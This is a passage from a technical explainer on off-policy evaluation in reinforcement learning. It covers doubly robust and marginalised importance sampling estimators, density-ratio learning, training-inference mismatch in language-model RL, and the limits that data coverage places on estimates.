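If the ratios are right, the average of ρ Q̂(s, a) over the behaviour policy's actions is Σ μ(a | s) × π(a | s)/μ(a | s) × Q̂(s, a), which equals V̂(s). These two terms therefore cancel on average, however wrong Q̂ is, and leave the ordinary importance sampling estimate. If Q̂ is right, r − Q̂(s, a) averages zero for every action, so the correction averages zero even with the wrong ratios, and V̂(s) is already correct.

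At the junction, for example, suppose Q̂ is 8 for both directions, so the prediction is 8, although the true values are 10 and 6. With the right weights, the average correction is 0.5 × 1.8 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.2 × (−2) = 1.6, which gives the true value, 9.6. But if the engineers also mistakenly believe that the behaviour policy turned left 80% of the time, their weights are 1.125 and 0.5, the average correction is 0.625, and the estimate is 8.625. In general, the bias is the average product of the error in the ratio and the error in Q̂, so it is small if both errors are small and zero if either error is zero.

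Jiang and Li extended the method to longer tasks by applying it at every step, from the end of the trajectory to the beginning:

D_t = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t (r_t + γ D_{t+1} − Q̂(s_t, a_t)),

with D = 0 after the last step. The estimate is the average of D₀ over all trajectories. If Q̂ is zero everywhere, this is per-decision importance sampling.

They also proved that a better Q̂ lowers only the part of the variance that comes from the choice of actions. Even with a perfect Q̂, the weights still multiply the effect of chance in the rewards and transitions. To keep the estimate unbiased, engineers must use separate data to train Q̂ and to calculate the correction. The target policy should not come from the correction data either, although developers often train a policy on the same records they want to use to evaluate it.

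In 2016, Thomas and Brunskill proposed two variants of the doubly robust estimator that accept some bias in return for lower variance. The weighted doubly robust estimator divides by the sum of the weights, as weighted importance sampling does. MAGIC uses the doubly robust method for the first part of a trajectory and the direct method for the rest, and combines the estimates from several switching points to minimise the estimated error.

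The error of all these variants generally still grows with trajectory length. Kallus and Uehara proved that if the future may depend on the whole history, the lowest error that any well-behaved estimator can achieve generally grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the process is Markov, the growth is generally only polynomial, and methods that weight states instead of trajectories can take advantage of this.

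### What the benchmarks found

Voloshin and colleagues compared 33 methods in eight simulated environments, from small graphs to the Atari driving game Enduro. They ran each target policy 10,000 times to find its true value and counted how often each method came within 10% of the most accurate one. MAGIC with fitted Q evaluation met this criterion in 30.0% of conditions, fitted Q evaluation alone in 23.7%, and the best form of importance sampling in 4.7%. No method was consistently the best. Methods that combined weights with a learned value function did not always beat the value function alone, especially when the two policies differed greatly or the environment was random. In Enduro, with episodes of 1,000 steps, no direct method was convincingly better than using the average return in the old data.

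They also questioned the belief that long tasks are the main problem. The largest possible weight is the largest ratio at any one step, raised to the power of the number of steps. Starting from a short task with similar policies, they increased this maximum by the same amount in two ways. The estimates became about 10 times less accurate when they lengthened the task, and about 100 times less accurate when they made the policies more different.

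*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) provides harder control tasks, such as a simulated humanoid with 21 joints to control and a robot hand that opens doors. Each task comes with between 10 and 96 policies whose true values were measured. In one group of tasks, the data have good coverage and the target policies were trained on those data. In the other, the data come from sources such as human demonstrations and the target policies were trained separately, so their behavior is likely to differ more from the behavior in the data.

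They scored estimators by the error in each estimated value, whether the estimates ranked the policies correctly, and how much return a developer would lose by choosing the policy with the highest estimate. If every estimate is too high by the same amount, a developer can still pick the best available policy, but an overseer may approve one that isn't good enough to deploy.

Estimated rankings of policies can be very good when the policies stay close to the data. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found rank correlations above 0.9 in most tasks for policies from two training methods that encourage this. For a third method that does not, the correlation was quite low on the hardest tasks. *Supervised Off-Policy Ranking* (2021) tested several standard estimators on 12 tasks and found that each had a negative rank correlation on at least one, meaning it tended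 to rank worse policies above better ones there.

Rawat's simulation of home visits is simple enough to isolate the reasons. It has two actions and five states, which describe how well a family is doing. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) of each of six estimators over 500 repetitions, and the last column gives that error as a percentage of the true value.

| Estimator | Error with 2,000 trajectories of 16 steps | Relative error with 500 trajectories of 64 steps |
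|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 0.11 | 3% |
| Weighted doubly robust | 0.34 | 21% |
| Doubly robust | 0.37 | 124% |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.46 | 29% |
| Per-decision importance sampling | 0.60 | 206% |
| Trajectory importance sampling | 1.56 | 285% |

A seventh estimator, which weights states, came second on both measures. These conditions were ideal for the direct method because its model could represent the environment exactly. Rawat therefore also used 500 trajectories of 16 steps to test what happens when the value model, the behaviour policy's probabilities or both are wrong.

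| Estimator | Value model | Probabilities | Bias | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct method | Right | Not used | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Direct method | Wrong | Not used | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Doubly robust | Right | Right | −0.03 | 0.76 |
| Doubly robust | Wrong | Right | −0.02 | 0.78 |
| Doubly robust | Right | Wrong | 0.08 | 6.42 |
| Doubly robust | Wrong | Wrong | 1.71 | 7.86 |
| Per-decision importance sampling | Not used | Right | −0.06 | 1.14 |
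| Per-decision importance sampling | Not used | Wrong | 79.12 | 86.68 |

As the theory predicts, the doubly robust estimator had almost no bias when either the probabilities or the model was right. But its error was 6.42 when only the probabilities were wrong, because the wrong weights amplified the noise. With 500 trajectories, the direct method with the wrong model was more accurate than the doubly robust estimator with both the probabilities and the model right.

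More data would change that order, because the wrong model's bias would stay at 0.38 while the doubly robust error should halve each time the number of trajectories quadruples. With the wrong value model and the right probabilities, the doubly robust error would match the direct method's at roughly 2,000 trajectories. The best choice therefore depends on the size of the model's bias, which engineers cannot measure directly from their data.

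### Choosing an estimator

In ordinary machine learning, developers compare models on data held back from training, where they know the right answers. They can't compare off-policy evaluation methods this way, because the right answer is the target policy's value, which is what they are trying to estimate. Benchmarks avoid this problem only because researchers can run every policy in a simulator. Voloshin and colleagues offer guidelines for choosing a method, but admit that engineers often can't tell which conditions apply to them, and recommend simple methods when in doubt. Engineers face the same problem within a single method, for example when they have trained several networks by fitted Q evaluation and each gives a different estimate.

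*Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) explains why the wrong function can score better than the true one when Q̂(s, a) is judged on held-out data by its average squared difference from the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Suppose a robot enters a lift that is equally likely to stop at a floor where it earns 10 points or at one where it earns nothing. Without discounting, the true values of the lift and the two floors are 5, 10 and 0. The true function is off by 5 on every lift ride, because the next floor is worth either 10 or 0, so its squared error is 25 per trip. A wrong function that understates the difference between the floors, with values of 5, 7.5 and 2.5, is off by 2.5 in the lift and again on the floor, so its squared error is only 12.5 per trip.

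The remedy is to average the differences before squaring them, so that good and bad luck cancel. For the true Q^π, the expected value of

f(s, a) × [Q(s, a) − r − γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)]

is zero for any function f, which researchers call a critic. A wrong Q can also give zero if the critic is badly chosen. Van der Laan and colleagues use the differences between the candidate functions as critics. If one candidate is close to the truth, the difference between it and another candidate is close to the other's error, and so draws attention to the places where the other is wrong. For each candidate, they calculate the average with every such critic, ignore its sign, subtract a penalty for large critics, and keep the worst result. The candidate with the lowest worst result wins the tournament.

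In the lift example, the difference between the two functions is zero in the lift, 2.5 on one floor and −2.5 on the other. With this critic, the wrong function scores 6.25 per trip before the penalty and the true one scores zero. The penalty is the same for both, so the true function is selected because its score is lower.

In tests on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the basic version of the method was often more accurate than an earlier tournament, and the two did about equally well on a second benchmark. The guarantee is relative to the best candidate, so if all the candidates are poor, the winner will be poor too. The basic version also needs a mathematical condition on how the target policy moves through the recorded states. Another version avoids this condition but needs an estimate of how much more often each state occurs under the target policy than in the data, which is itself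 difficult to obtain.

Rare states make it harder to choose between value functions, as well as to estimate a policy's performance. Van der Laan and colleagues show that a version of the earlier tournament can select a poor candidate when the candidates differ mainly in rare states that the held-out data miss. If two value functions for the delivery robot disagree only about the dock edge, and no held-out trajectory goes near it, they score identically on those data.

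## Reweighting states by density ratios

The weights of whole trajectories become extreme because they contain one ratio for every action. Many of these ratios are unnecessary when different routes lead to the same state. Suppose two corridors leave the delivery robot's junction and meet again at the mail room. As before, the behaviour policy turns left half the time and the target policy turns left 90% of the time. At the mail room, a trajectory has a weight of 1.8 if it took the left corridor and 0.2 if it took the right. But the robot reaches the mail room in every round under both policies, so a reward it collects there needs no correction for the route.

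### One weight for each state

The density ratio of a state is its occupancy under the target policy divided by its occupancy under the behaviour policy:

w(s) = d^π(s) / d^μ(s)

In the example, the ratio is 1.8 for the left corridor, 0.2 for the right corridor and 1 for the mail room. To estimate the target policy's return, engineers multiply each recorded reward by the density ratio of the state and by the ratio for the one action that earned the reward:

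V̂ = 1/(1 − γ) × average of [w(s) × π(a | s)/μ(a | s) × r]

This method, called marginalised importance sampling, averages over the recorded steps and discounts later ones. It works because w(s) d^μ(s) = d^π(s), so the weights turn the old policy's occupancy into the new policy's.

The density ratio replaces the product of all earlier action ratios. At each step, it equals the average of that product over the recorded trajectories that reach the state. At the mail room, this average is 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1. Averaging removes the noise from the route, but it is valid only if the state is Markov, meaning that once the agent is in the state, the route it took there doesn't affect what happens next.

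The gain can be large. When the robot made 20 such choices in a row, trajectory weights estimated a return of 1 from 1,000 trajectories with a standard error of about 4.5. If the whole return comes from one reward at the end, and the choices do not affect which states come later, then every density ratio is 1, only the ratio for the last action remains, and the standard error is 0.025. *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (Xie, Ma and Wang, 2019) uses a similar example and proves that, with enough data, the squared error of its estimator grows no faster than the cube of the task's length, whereas with trajectory weights it can grow exponentially.

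Kallus and Uehara use density ratios in the doubly robust estimator instead of products of per-step importance ratios. The estimator's bias depends on the product of the errors in the density ratios and in the Q-values. With n trajectories, each error can therefore shrink as slowly as n^(−1/4), and the estimate still reaches the lowest error possible in large samples.

### Learning the ratio from the balance of visits

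Nobody has run the target policy, so its occupancy is unknown. But occupancies have to balance. The robot can be in a state only because its round began there or because it has just moved there:

d^π(s′) = (1 − γ) p(s₀ = s′) + γ Σ d^π(s) π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

The sum runs over all states s and actions a. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, Xie and colleagues solve an undiscounted version of this equation one step at a time. They count how many rounds begin in each state and weight every recorded move by its action ratio to estimate how often the target policy would move from each state to the next. If 500 of 1,000 recorded moves at the junction go left, each with a weight of 1.8, the estimated share of rounds in the left corridor is 0.9. The recorded share is 0.5, so the density ratio is 1.8.

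Counting is impossible when almost every state is new, as with camera images. Engineers can then train a neural network for w and test it against the balance equation. For any function f of the state, the right w satisfies

E[w(s) f(s)] = (1 − γ) E[f(s₀)] + γ E[w(s) × π(a | s)/μ(a | s) × f(s′)],

where the averages containing w run over the recorded data. If the two sides differ for some f, the ratio is wrong. Xie and colleagues credit Liu and others with having applied importance sampling to average occupancies in 2018.

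DualDICE, a related method that Nachum and others published in 2019, learns the ratio for a state and action together. The learned ratio already includes the action ratio, so the records do not have to include the behaviour policy's probabilities. DualDICE inspired a method for comparing two environments, which Katdare, Liu and Driggs Campbell presented in *Off Environment Evaluation Using Convex Risk Minimization* (2021).

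### Learning the ratio with a classifier

The balance equation is unnecessary if developers have sample states from both distributions, for instance from training and from a short trial in the deployment setting. They can train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, describe this as a common approach in many areas of machine learning. With equally many samples from each set, the best possible classifier gives the probability

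c(s) = d_deployment(s) / (d_deployment(s) + d_training(s))

that s came from deployment, so the density ratio is c(s)/(1 − c(s)). If the dock edge is 100 times as common in deployment, for example, the classifier should give it a probability of 100/101, or about 0.99.

Developers can learn from the trial which states occur, but they may still have to take the rewards from the training records. If the trial includes the dock and the training records do not, the classifier can show that the dock is missing from those records, but developers have no recorded reward at the dock to reweight.

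### Evaluating a policy in a changed environment

Reweighting states by density ratios corrects only for how often the agent visits each state. For the robot, this gives an estimated loss of 528 points per 1,000 rounds, but the actual loss in deployment is 780.

Katdare and colleagues developed a correction for changes in how the world responds, which they call off-environment evaluation. It estimates how well a policy would do in an environment with the same states, actions, rewards and starting states as a simulator but different transition probabilities. They run the policy in the simulator and multiply each reward by the product, over the steps so far, of

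ζ(s′ | s, a) = P′(s′ | s, a) / P(s′ | s, a),

where P′ belongs to the deployment environment and P to the simulator. This is the factor that standard off-policy estimators leave out.

To estimate ζ, they train two networks. One learns the density ratio between the environments for complete transitions (s, a, s′), and the other learns it for states and actions (s, a). Dividing the first ratio by the second removes any difference in how often the two data sets contain a given state and action, leaving only the difference in how likely each next state is to follow.

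The method needs recorded transitions from the deployment environment. A different policy may have produced them, and they need not include rewards, because the method assumes that the reward function stays the same. But they must cover the situations that the evaluated policy will meet. Predicting how the delivery robot would cope with a wet ramp, for example, requires data from a robot that has already driven on one. The simulator must also be able to produce every outcome that occurs in reality, because reweighting can't add an outcome, such as a skid, that the simulator never generates.

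In a test on a real robot arm, Katdare and colleagues predicted the score of a simple controller that moved the arm to five goals. The true score was −0.911. Using the simulator alone, they predicted −1.181, an error of about 30%. Their corrected prediction was −1.095, an error of about 20%. In simulations of a pole balanced on a cart, they trained with a gravity of 10 m/s² and tested at values from 7.5 to 15. The predictions were close to the true performance but got worse as the test environment differed more from the training one.

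The method multiplies ζ over the steps, which brings back the problem that density ratios avoid. Its error bound grows exponentially with the length of the task, and the researchers kept to about 100 steps to limit the error.

### Effective sample size and the missing dock

When a few weights are much larger than the rest, most of the data hardly affect the estimate. Engineers often measure this with the effective sample size:

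n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

It equals the number of data points if all weights are the same and falls towards 1 if a single weight dominates.

Suppose engineers have records of 1,000 training rounds. The robot has a 0.1% chance of reaching the dock edge in each training round and a 10% chance in each deployment round. A round in which it reaches the edge should have a weight of 0.1/0.001 = 100, and any other round 0.9/0.999, or about 0.9. The probability that it never reaches the edge in the 1,000 recorded rounds is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

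| Rounds with a dock visit | Probability | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 1,000 |
| 1 | 37% | 93 |
| 2 | 18% | 58 |

The effective sample size measures how unevenly the weights fall on the recorded rounds, so it can't detect a kind of round that nobody recorded. It is at its maximum when the dock is missing from the data and falls as the data contain more information about the dock.

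The estimated loss is wrong too. If the data include no dock visits, the reweighted total is about 28 points per 1,000 rounds instead of 528. If they include one, the dock adds 1,000 points if the robot made a mistake on that visit and nothing if it did not, while the dock's true contribution is 500. An effective sample size of 93 is at least a warning that the estimate depends on very little data.

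Learning the ratio from data does not solve this problem. Xie and colleagues set the ratio of an unvisited state to zero. If the records never include the dock, a function f that is zero everywhere except at the dock makes both sides of the balance equation zero, so any ratio for the dock passes the test. Xie and colleagues assume that the behaviour policy has some chance of reaching every state the target policy reaches, which they call necessary for any estimator that becomes exact with unlimited data. The robot's data satisfy this assumption because the training policy reaches the dock once in 1,000 rounds, but the assumption guarantees only that the dock will appear in the records eventually.

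### Distributions that are far apart

A classifier can give poor ratios even when both data sets are large. It should give the dock a probability of 0.990 if the true ratio is 100 and 0.999 if it is 1,000. Both values identify the source almost perfectly, so choosing the wrong one barely changes the training loss. Rhodes and colleagues call this the density-chasm problem.

They demonstrated it on samples from two bell curves with the same centre, one a million times narrower than the other. Their classifier had a single adjustable parameter and could represent the true ratio exactly, and they searched a grid of values for the best one. With 10,000 samples, the estimate was still far from the true ratio, but neither the model nor the search caused the error. The error fell by only a constant amount each time the number of samples was multiplied by a constant factor.

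In experiments by Rhodes and colleagues, classifiers typically failed when the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distributions exceeded about 20 nats. The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of the density ratio over samples from the first distribution, measured in nats. At 20 nats, a typical ratio is e²⁰, or about 500 million. Rhodes and colleagues note that divergences of hundreds of nats easily occur in data with many dimensions, such as images.

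Their remedy is to create intermediate data sets by gradually blending samples from one distribution with samples from the other. With two intermediate distributions, for example, the ratio becomes

p₀/p₃ = p₀/p₁ × p₁/p₂ × p₂/p₃

Neighbouring distributions are hard to tell apart, so a classifier has to learn each ratio accurately. In the example with the two bell curves, this telescoping estimate was almost exactly right with the same 10,000 samples.

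But each classifier learns from two neighbouring data sets, and the final ratio requires all of them to work on samples from the two ends, which is itself a distribution shift. Rhodes and colleagues noticed this mismatch in 2020 and found that it caused no trouble in their experiments. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (Srivastava, Han and colleagues, 2023), which all three of the 2020 researchers co-wrote, showed that it could. The 2023 experiment used two narrow, well-separated bell curves with three intermediate distributions between them. Each of the four classifiers was accurate on its own training data but wrong on samples from the ends, and the product of their estimates was also wrong on those samples.

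Srivastava and colleagues replace the chain with one classifier that learns to distinguish all the distributions at once, so it trains on samples from the ends as well as the middle. The difference between its scores for two distributions gives the logarithm of their density ratio. This method was more accurate than telescoping in many of their tests, provided the added distributions overlapped with both ends.

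Better classifiers cannot remove every limit. Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios*, study the average of log(p₀/p₁) over samples from a third distribution, p∗. Such averages arise, for instance, when researchers compare how well two models fit real data. Suppose a developer knows p₀ and p₁ perfectly and has N samples from p∗. If a method produces confidence intervals that are valid whatever p∗ is, then with high probability their width is at least

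KL(p∗ ‖ p₀) + KL(p∗ ‖ p₁) − 2 ln N

If the two divergences add up to 40 nats, the interval is at least 26 nats wide with 1,000 samples and at least 12 nats wide with a million. A developer who can safely make assumptions about p∗ may get a narrower interval. The result concerns average log ratios, so it does not directly limit estimates of a policy's return.

### Capped and flattened weights

Capping density ratios has the same drawback as capping trajectory weights. With a cap of 10, the dock would contribute 50 points instead of 500, reducing the estimated loss from 528 to 78. The weights would be more even, so the effective sample size would rise even though the estimate had become worse.

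Another way to reduce variance is to flatten the weights by raising them to a small power. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) used this for reward models in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of replies, then scores a language model's output during training. As the language model changes, its replies come to differ from those people judged, and the scores become unreliable. Ackermann and colleagues periodically retrained the reward model on the old judgments, giving more weight to replies the current language model was more likely to write.

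In three runs, a small model was trained to summarise posts, and a larger reward model stood in for human judges. The reward model scored the small model's summaries above reference summaries 62.9% of the time after standard training, 71.4% with one round of reweighting and 73.6% with two.

It is unclear how much of this gain came from the weights. The researchers raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of 100 into 1.005 and a ratio of a million into 1.014. They also changed a penalty that keeps the language model close to an earlier version of itself, and tested that change separately in single runs. Standard training scored 59.6%, the new penalty alone 67.5%, and the full method 68.6% with one round of reweighting and 71.7% with two. Most of the improvement therefore came without reweighting.

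Weights may also matter little when developers use them to train a large network. If the network is flexible enough to make the best possible prediction for every input separately, it can minimise every term of the loss at once, and multiplying the terms by different weights does not change the solution. Weights matter when the model has to compromise between inputs. Ackermann and colleagues accordingly attribute the failure of reward models to a shift in inputs combined with a model that cannot represent people's preferences exactly. In their clearest demonstration, they used a network with only four hidden units and did not flatten the weights. This objection does not apply to off-policy evaluation by importance sampling, where the weights multiply the recorded rewards directly.

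### When two engines disagree about a language model

For a language model, the state is the whole text so far, and the model can reach a given text only by writing exactly those tokens. The density ratio of a text is therefore the product of the ratios of all its tokens, so weighting states is no better than weighting trajectories.

This became a practical problem because developers usually run reinforcement learning with two programs, an inference engine that writes the replies and a training engine that calculates the updates. Even with identical parameters, the two engines do the arithmetic slightly differently and assign different probabilities to the same token. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their components for each token. A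 rounding difference can change which components the model uses.

Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, showed that this disagreement can ruin training by itself. They built an inference engine whose probabilities match the training engine's exactly, and compared it with a standard engine. With the standard engine, a 30-billion-parameter model improved at competition mathematics at first, but then its score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With the exact engine, the score reached 0.534.

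The usual correction multiplies each token's part of the update by the training engine's probability for the token divided by the inference engine's. Yu and colleagues point out that this corrects the choice of the next token but not the distribution of the text before it. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) measured how large the uncorrected part can be. With an inference engine that stored numbers in eight bits, the two engines' log-probabilities for single tokens differed by about 0.02 nats. Over a long reply, the difference added up to 8.9 nats, or a factor of about 7,000.

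Correcting for the shift in the preceding text as well would mean weighting by such factors. Yu and colleagues tested two methods that multiply the ratios over the whole reply and then cap or discard extreme results. On three models, neither did as well as the best methods that treat each token separately.

Their own method also works token by token. It caps the ratio at 1 + 2.3(1 − p), where p is the training engine's probability for the token. The cap is higher for unlikely tokens because the same disagreement between the engines changes their ratios more. It is 1.02 for a token with probability 0.99 and 3.07 for one with probability 0.1. The method was tested on three models with five sets of mathematics problems, and average accuracy was 34.8%, 37.2% and 69.9%, compared with 31.0%, 35.8% and 68.3% without correction. The next-best method was always within 0.7 points, which is about as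 much as results varied between runs.

Zhong and colleagues nearly matched the results of their exact engine by capping each token's ratio and discarding replies in which the total disagreement was too large. Discarding replies can remove useful training data.

Out-of-date parameters are a second source of disagreement. To save time, developers often let the inference engine keep generating text with old parameters while the training engine computes new ones. Li and colleagues compared the two sources on a 0.6-billion-parameter model that learned to solve arithmetic puzzles. One of the corrections they tested was score centring. The gradients of the log-probabilities average to zero under the model's own probabilities, but not under another engine's. The nonzero average pushes the model towards or away from that engine's output regardless of which tokens did better, and score centring subtracts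 this push.

The table shows accuracy after 40 training steps, averaged over three runs. The model solved 8.2% of the puzzles before training and 46.5% after training without either source of disagreement.

| Correction | Eight-bit inference engine | Old parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Token ratios, capped at 2 | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centring | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Capped ratios and score centring | 46.0% | 32.0% |

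With the eight-bit engine, leaving the preceding text uncorrected did no visible harm, despite the factor of 7,000. The rounding differences stayed about the same throughout training. With old parameters, the gap grows at every update, and any error the correction leaves carries into the next update and widens the gap further.

In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, training with capped ratios began to go wrong at step 11, when the effective sample size of the ratios fell below half the number of tokens. Li and colleagues therefore copy the new parameters to the inference engine whenever the effective sample size falls below that threshold. They also use centring to address rounding differences and clipped ratios to address the effect of old parameters. The full method reached 51.9% accuracy, compared with 57.6% for training without any disagreement and 0.5% for capped ratios alone.

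When they left out the copying, two of three runs ended with lower accuracy than the untrained model. The researchers' main measure of error had stayed low because they calculated it on text from the old parameters. In the new model's own replies, about 90% of the divergence from the original model came from tokens the original would have chosen less than once in 1,000. The old parameters almost never produced the text in which the new model failed, just as most of the robot's training rounds never reached the dock.

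Unlike in the dock example, the effective sample size was a useful warning here, and in the full method, copying the parameters when it crossed a threshold prevented the collapse. But when Li and colleagues used the same threshold with capped ratios alone, one of three runs still collapsed, and the model wrote replies up to the length limit.

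## When the data do not contain the states that matter

Reweighting can make one recorded visit to the dock count as 100, but it cannot add visits that were never recorded. The accuracy of any estimate therefore depends on coverage, the extent to which the data contain the states the target policy will reach and the actions it will take there.

### Absent and thinly covered states

A common measure of coverage is the largest density ratio of any state and action, which researchers call the concentrability coefficient. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

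C = max d^π(s, a) / d^μ(s, a),

where the maximum is over all states and actions, and at each step of the task. If the two policies are the same, C is 1. If the target policy reaches the dock edge 100 times as often as the behaviour policy, C is at least 100. If the target policy reaches a state that the behaviour policy never reaches, C is infinite.

A state is absent if its probability under the behaviour policy is zero, and thinly covered if that probability is small but positive. According to *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026), absence biases an estimate, while thin coverage increases the variance of weighted estimates and the extrapolation error of learned value functions. More data from the same policy will eventually fix thin coverage, but not absence. Engineers often can't tell from the records which problem they have.

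Whether a dataset has enough coverage depends on the policy. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that evaluating one policy requires data only along the path that policy takes. The same data can therefore be enough to evaluate a policy but not to find the best one.

Coverage also gets worse as engineers describe each state in more detail. The extra detail guards against hidden influences on the outcome, but it also splits the data into smaller groups. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) describes this trade-off and reports that strict coverage is more restrictive than expected in many studies. Language models are an extreme case because almost every long conversation in the records is a state that occurs only once.

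### Any value fits an absent state

Suppose a new policy sends the delivery robot to the building's second dock in 10% of its rounds, and no recorded round ever went there. If the robot stops at the edge, it earns 10 points from there on. If it drives off, it gets −90. The policy's average return is 10 points lower in the second case, but the old records are the same in both, so no method can use them to tell the two cases apart.

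Jia and colleagues use the same argument for states that are rare in the data. If one state has a reward of either +1 or −1 and all others have zero, an estimator needs at least one sample of that state to determine which reward it has. This takes 1,000 samples on average if the state makes up a thousandth of the data. If the state is absent from the data, no number of samples is enough. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) proves a general version of this result for actions that the behaviour policy never takes in some situations. Estimating the effects of those actions requires either assuming a link between them and the recorded effects, or trying the actions.

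Estimators still return a number, but each relies on a different assumption. Ordinary importance sampling counts the return from rounds at the second dock as zero. Weighted importance sampling assumes it matches the average of the other rounds. Fitted Q evaluation uses whatever value its network extrapolates.

An assumption about missing data can decide the whole result. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) examines ICU-Sepsis, a simulated environment that other researchers built from hospital records of patients with sepsis. It has 713 states and 25 possible treatments in each. The builders estimated a treatment's effect in a state only if doctors had given it there more than 20 times. Of the 17,825 combinations of state and treatment, 2,238 met that threshold, so the builders had to fill in the rest by assumption.

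By default, the software assumes that a rarely given treatment has the average effect of the well-recorded treatments in the same state. It also has an option under which the patient dies after such a treatment. Under the default rule, the survival rate is 78% both for a policy that picks treatments at random and for the doctors' policy. Under the other rule, it is 1% for the random policy and 42% for the doctors' policy.

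### Exponentially many samples despite correct features

A learned value function could fill such gaps by generalising from the states in the data. This can work well in ordinary prediction. Suppose d numbers, called features, describe each case, and the quantity to predict is a weighted sum of them. A model can learn the weights from a moderate number of examples if they vary enough in every direction. Its predictions are then accurate even for combinations of features that are not in the examples.

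Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that the same reasoning fails for tasks with many steps. They assumed that the Q-function of every policy is exactly a weighted sum of d known features, and that the data cover all feature directions as evenly as possible. Even then, for any estimator there is a task with H steps where the estimator needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to get a policy's value roughly right.

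The proof uses a task in which a small error at least doubles at every step. In the version with eight features, each step has four ordinary states, which appear in the data, and one special state, which does not. One action leads from any ordinary state to the next step's special state. The policy being evaluated is in the special state at every step. The features are defined so that the special state's value must be half the sum of the four ordinary states' values for the action that leads to the next special state, which is twice their average.

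An estimator works backwards from the last step. Suppose the rewards recorded in that step's four ordinary states are, by chance, 0.01 too high. The estimate for that step's special state is then 0.02 too high. One step earlier, the action from each ordinary state leads to this special state, so the estimates for those ordinary states are also 0.02 too high, and the estimate for that step's special state is 0.04 too high. The error doubles with each step, so after ten steps it is 0.01 × 2¹⁰ = 10.24, although the policy's true value is either 0 or 1.

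A better estimator would not help. In the ten-step version, the data from a policy worth 0 and one worth 1 differ only in the chance that the last reward is +1 rather than −1, which is 50% in one case and about 50.05% in the other. Detecting this difference takes on the order of 4¹⁰ samples, or a million, and with 20 steps it takes about a trillion. The assumption about the features links the missing state to the recorded ones, so the missing state's value is no longer arbitrary, but the link is too sensitive to be useful.

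Choosing the data differently does not remove the problem in general. *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a similar exponential bound that Zanette proved in 2021 and that holds for any data distribution.

### Data that cover every reachable state

In Wang, Foster and Kakade's task, the decisive state was missing from the data. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues showed in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that estimation can be infeasible even if the data cover every state that any policy can reach. In their example, C is at most 16, and the estimator has only two candidate value functions, one of which is correct for every policy.

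The agent in this example can take a known reward or move to a random state in a large group of "planted" states. A planted state leads to a reward of 1 with some probability and otherwise to nothing. The data also contain "unplanted" states, which the agent can never reach and which sometimes lead to a different end state. Nothing in the data labels a state as planted or unplanted. The example has two versions:

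| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of these states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a planted state leads to the reward | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unplanted state leads to the other end state | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Share of all recorded moves that lead to the reward | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Share of all recorded moves that lead to the other end state | 3/8 | 3/8 |

The agent's chance of a reward is twice as high in version B, but the totals in the data are identical. An estimator could tell the versions apart only by seeing the same states repeatedly and working out which are planted. The number of samples needed grows at least with the cube root of the number of states, which is practically unlimited for an agent that sees camera images. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues call the cause over-coverage, meaning that the data include states the agent cannot reach. Without those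 states, the chance of a reward would be easy to estimate.

Data with unreachable states are artificial, and complete trajectories from a single behaviour policy might still have been enough. Jia and colleagues proved that they are not, using examples in which C grows no faster than the cube of the number of steps but the number of trajectories needed grows exponentially. For 50 steps, the cube is 125,000, while 2⁵⁰ is about 10¹⁵.

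One explanation is that an estimator has to merge states it cannot tell apart. If nearly every state appears only once and the candidate value functions give two states the same values, nothing in the data separates them, even though they may lead to different places. In one example, the target policy leaves a pair of such states within two steps, but in the merged data it appears to mostly stay there. The behaviour policy's chance of still being in the pair roughly halves at each step, so the estimator depends on a part of the environment that barely appears in the data and that the target policy has already left.

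### Conditions that make estimation feasible

These results all concern worst cases, which extra conditions can rule out. One such condition is that the data stay close to the target policy. Wang, Foster and Kakade derived a bound on the squared error with one factor per step, which measures how far the features that the target policy encounters next exceed those in the data. Over 50 steps, the product of these factors is about 117 if each is 1.1 and about 10¹⁵ if each is 2.

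Another condition, completeness, requires that when fitted Q evaluation starts from any function the model can represent, the model can also represent the values the method calculates for the step before. The eight-feature task does not meet this condition. If the next special state has value x, the method calculates x for the ordinary states and x plus a fixed reward for the special one, but the features force the special state's value to be 2x. The two values for the special state agree only when x is exactly right, so any error grows.

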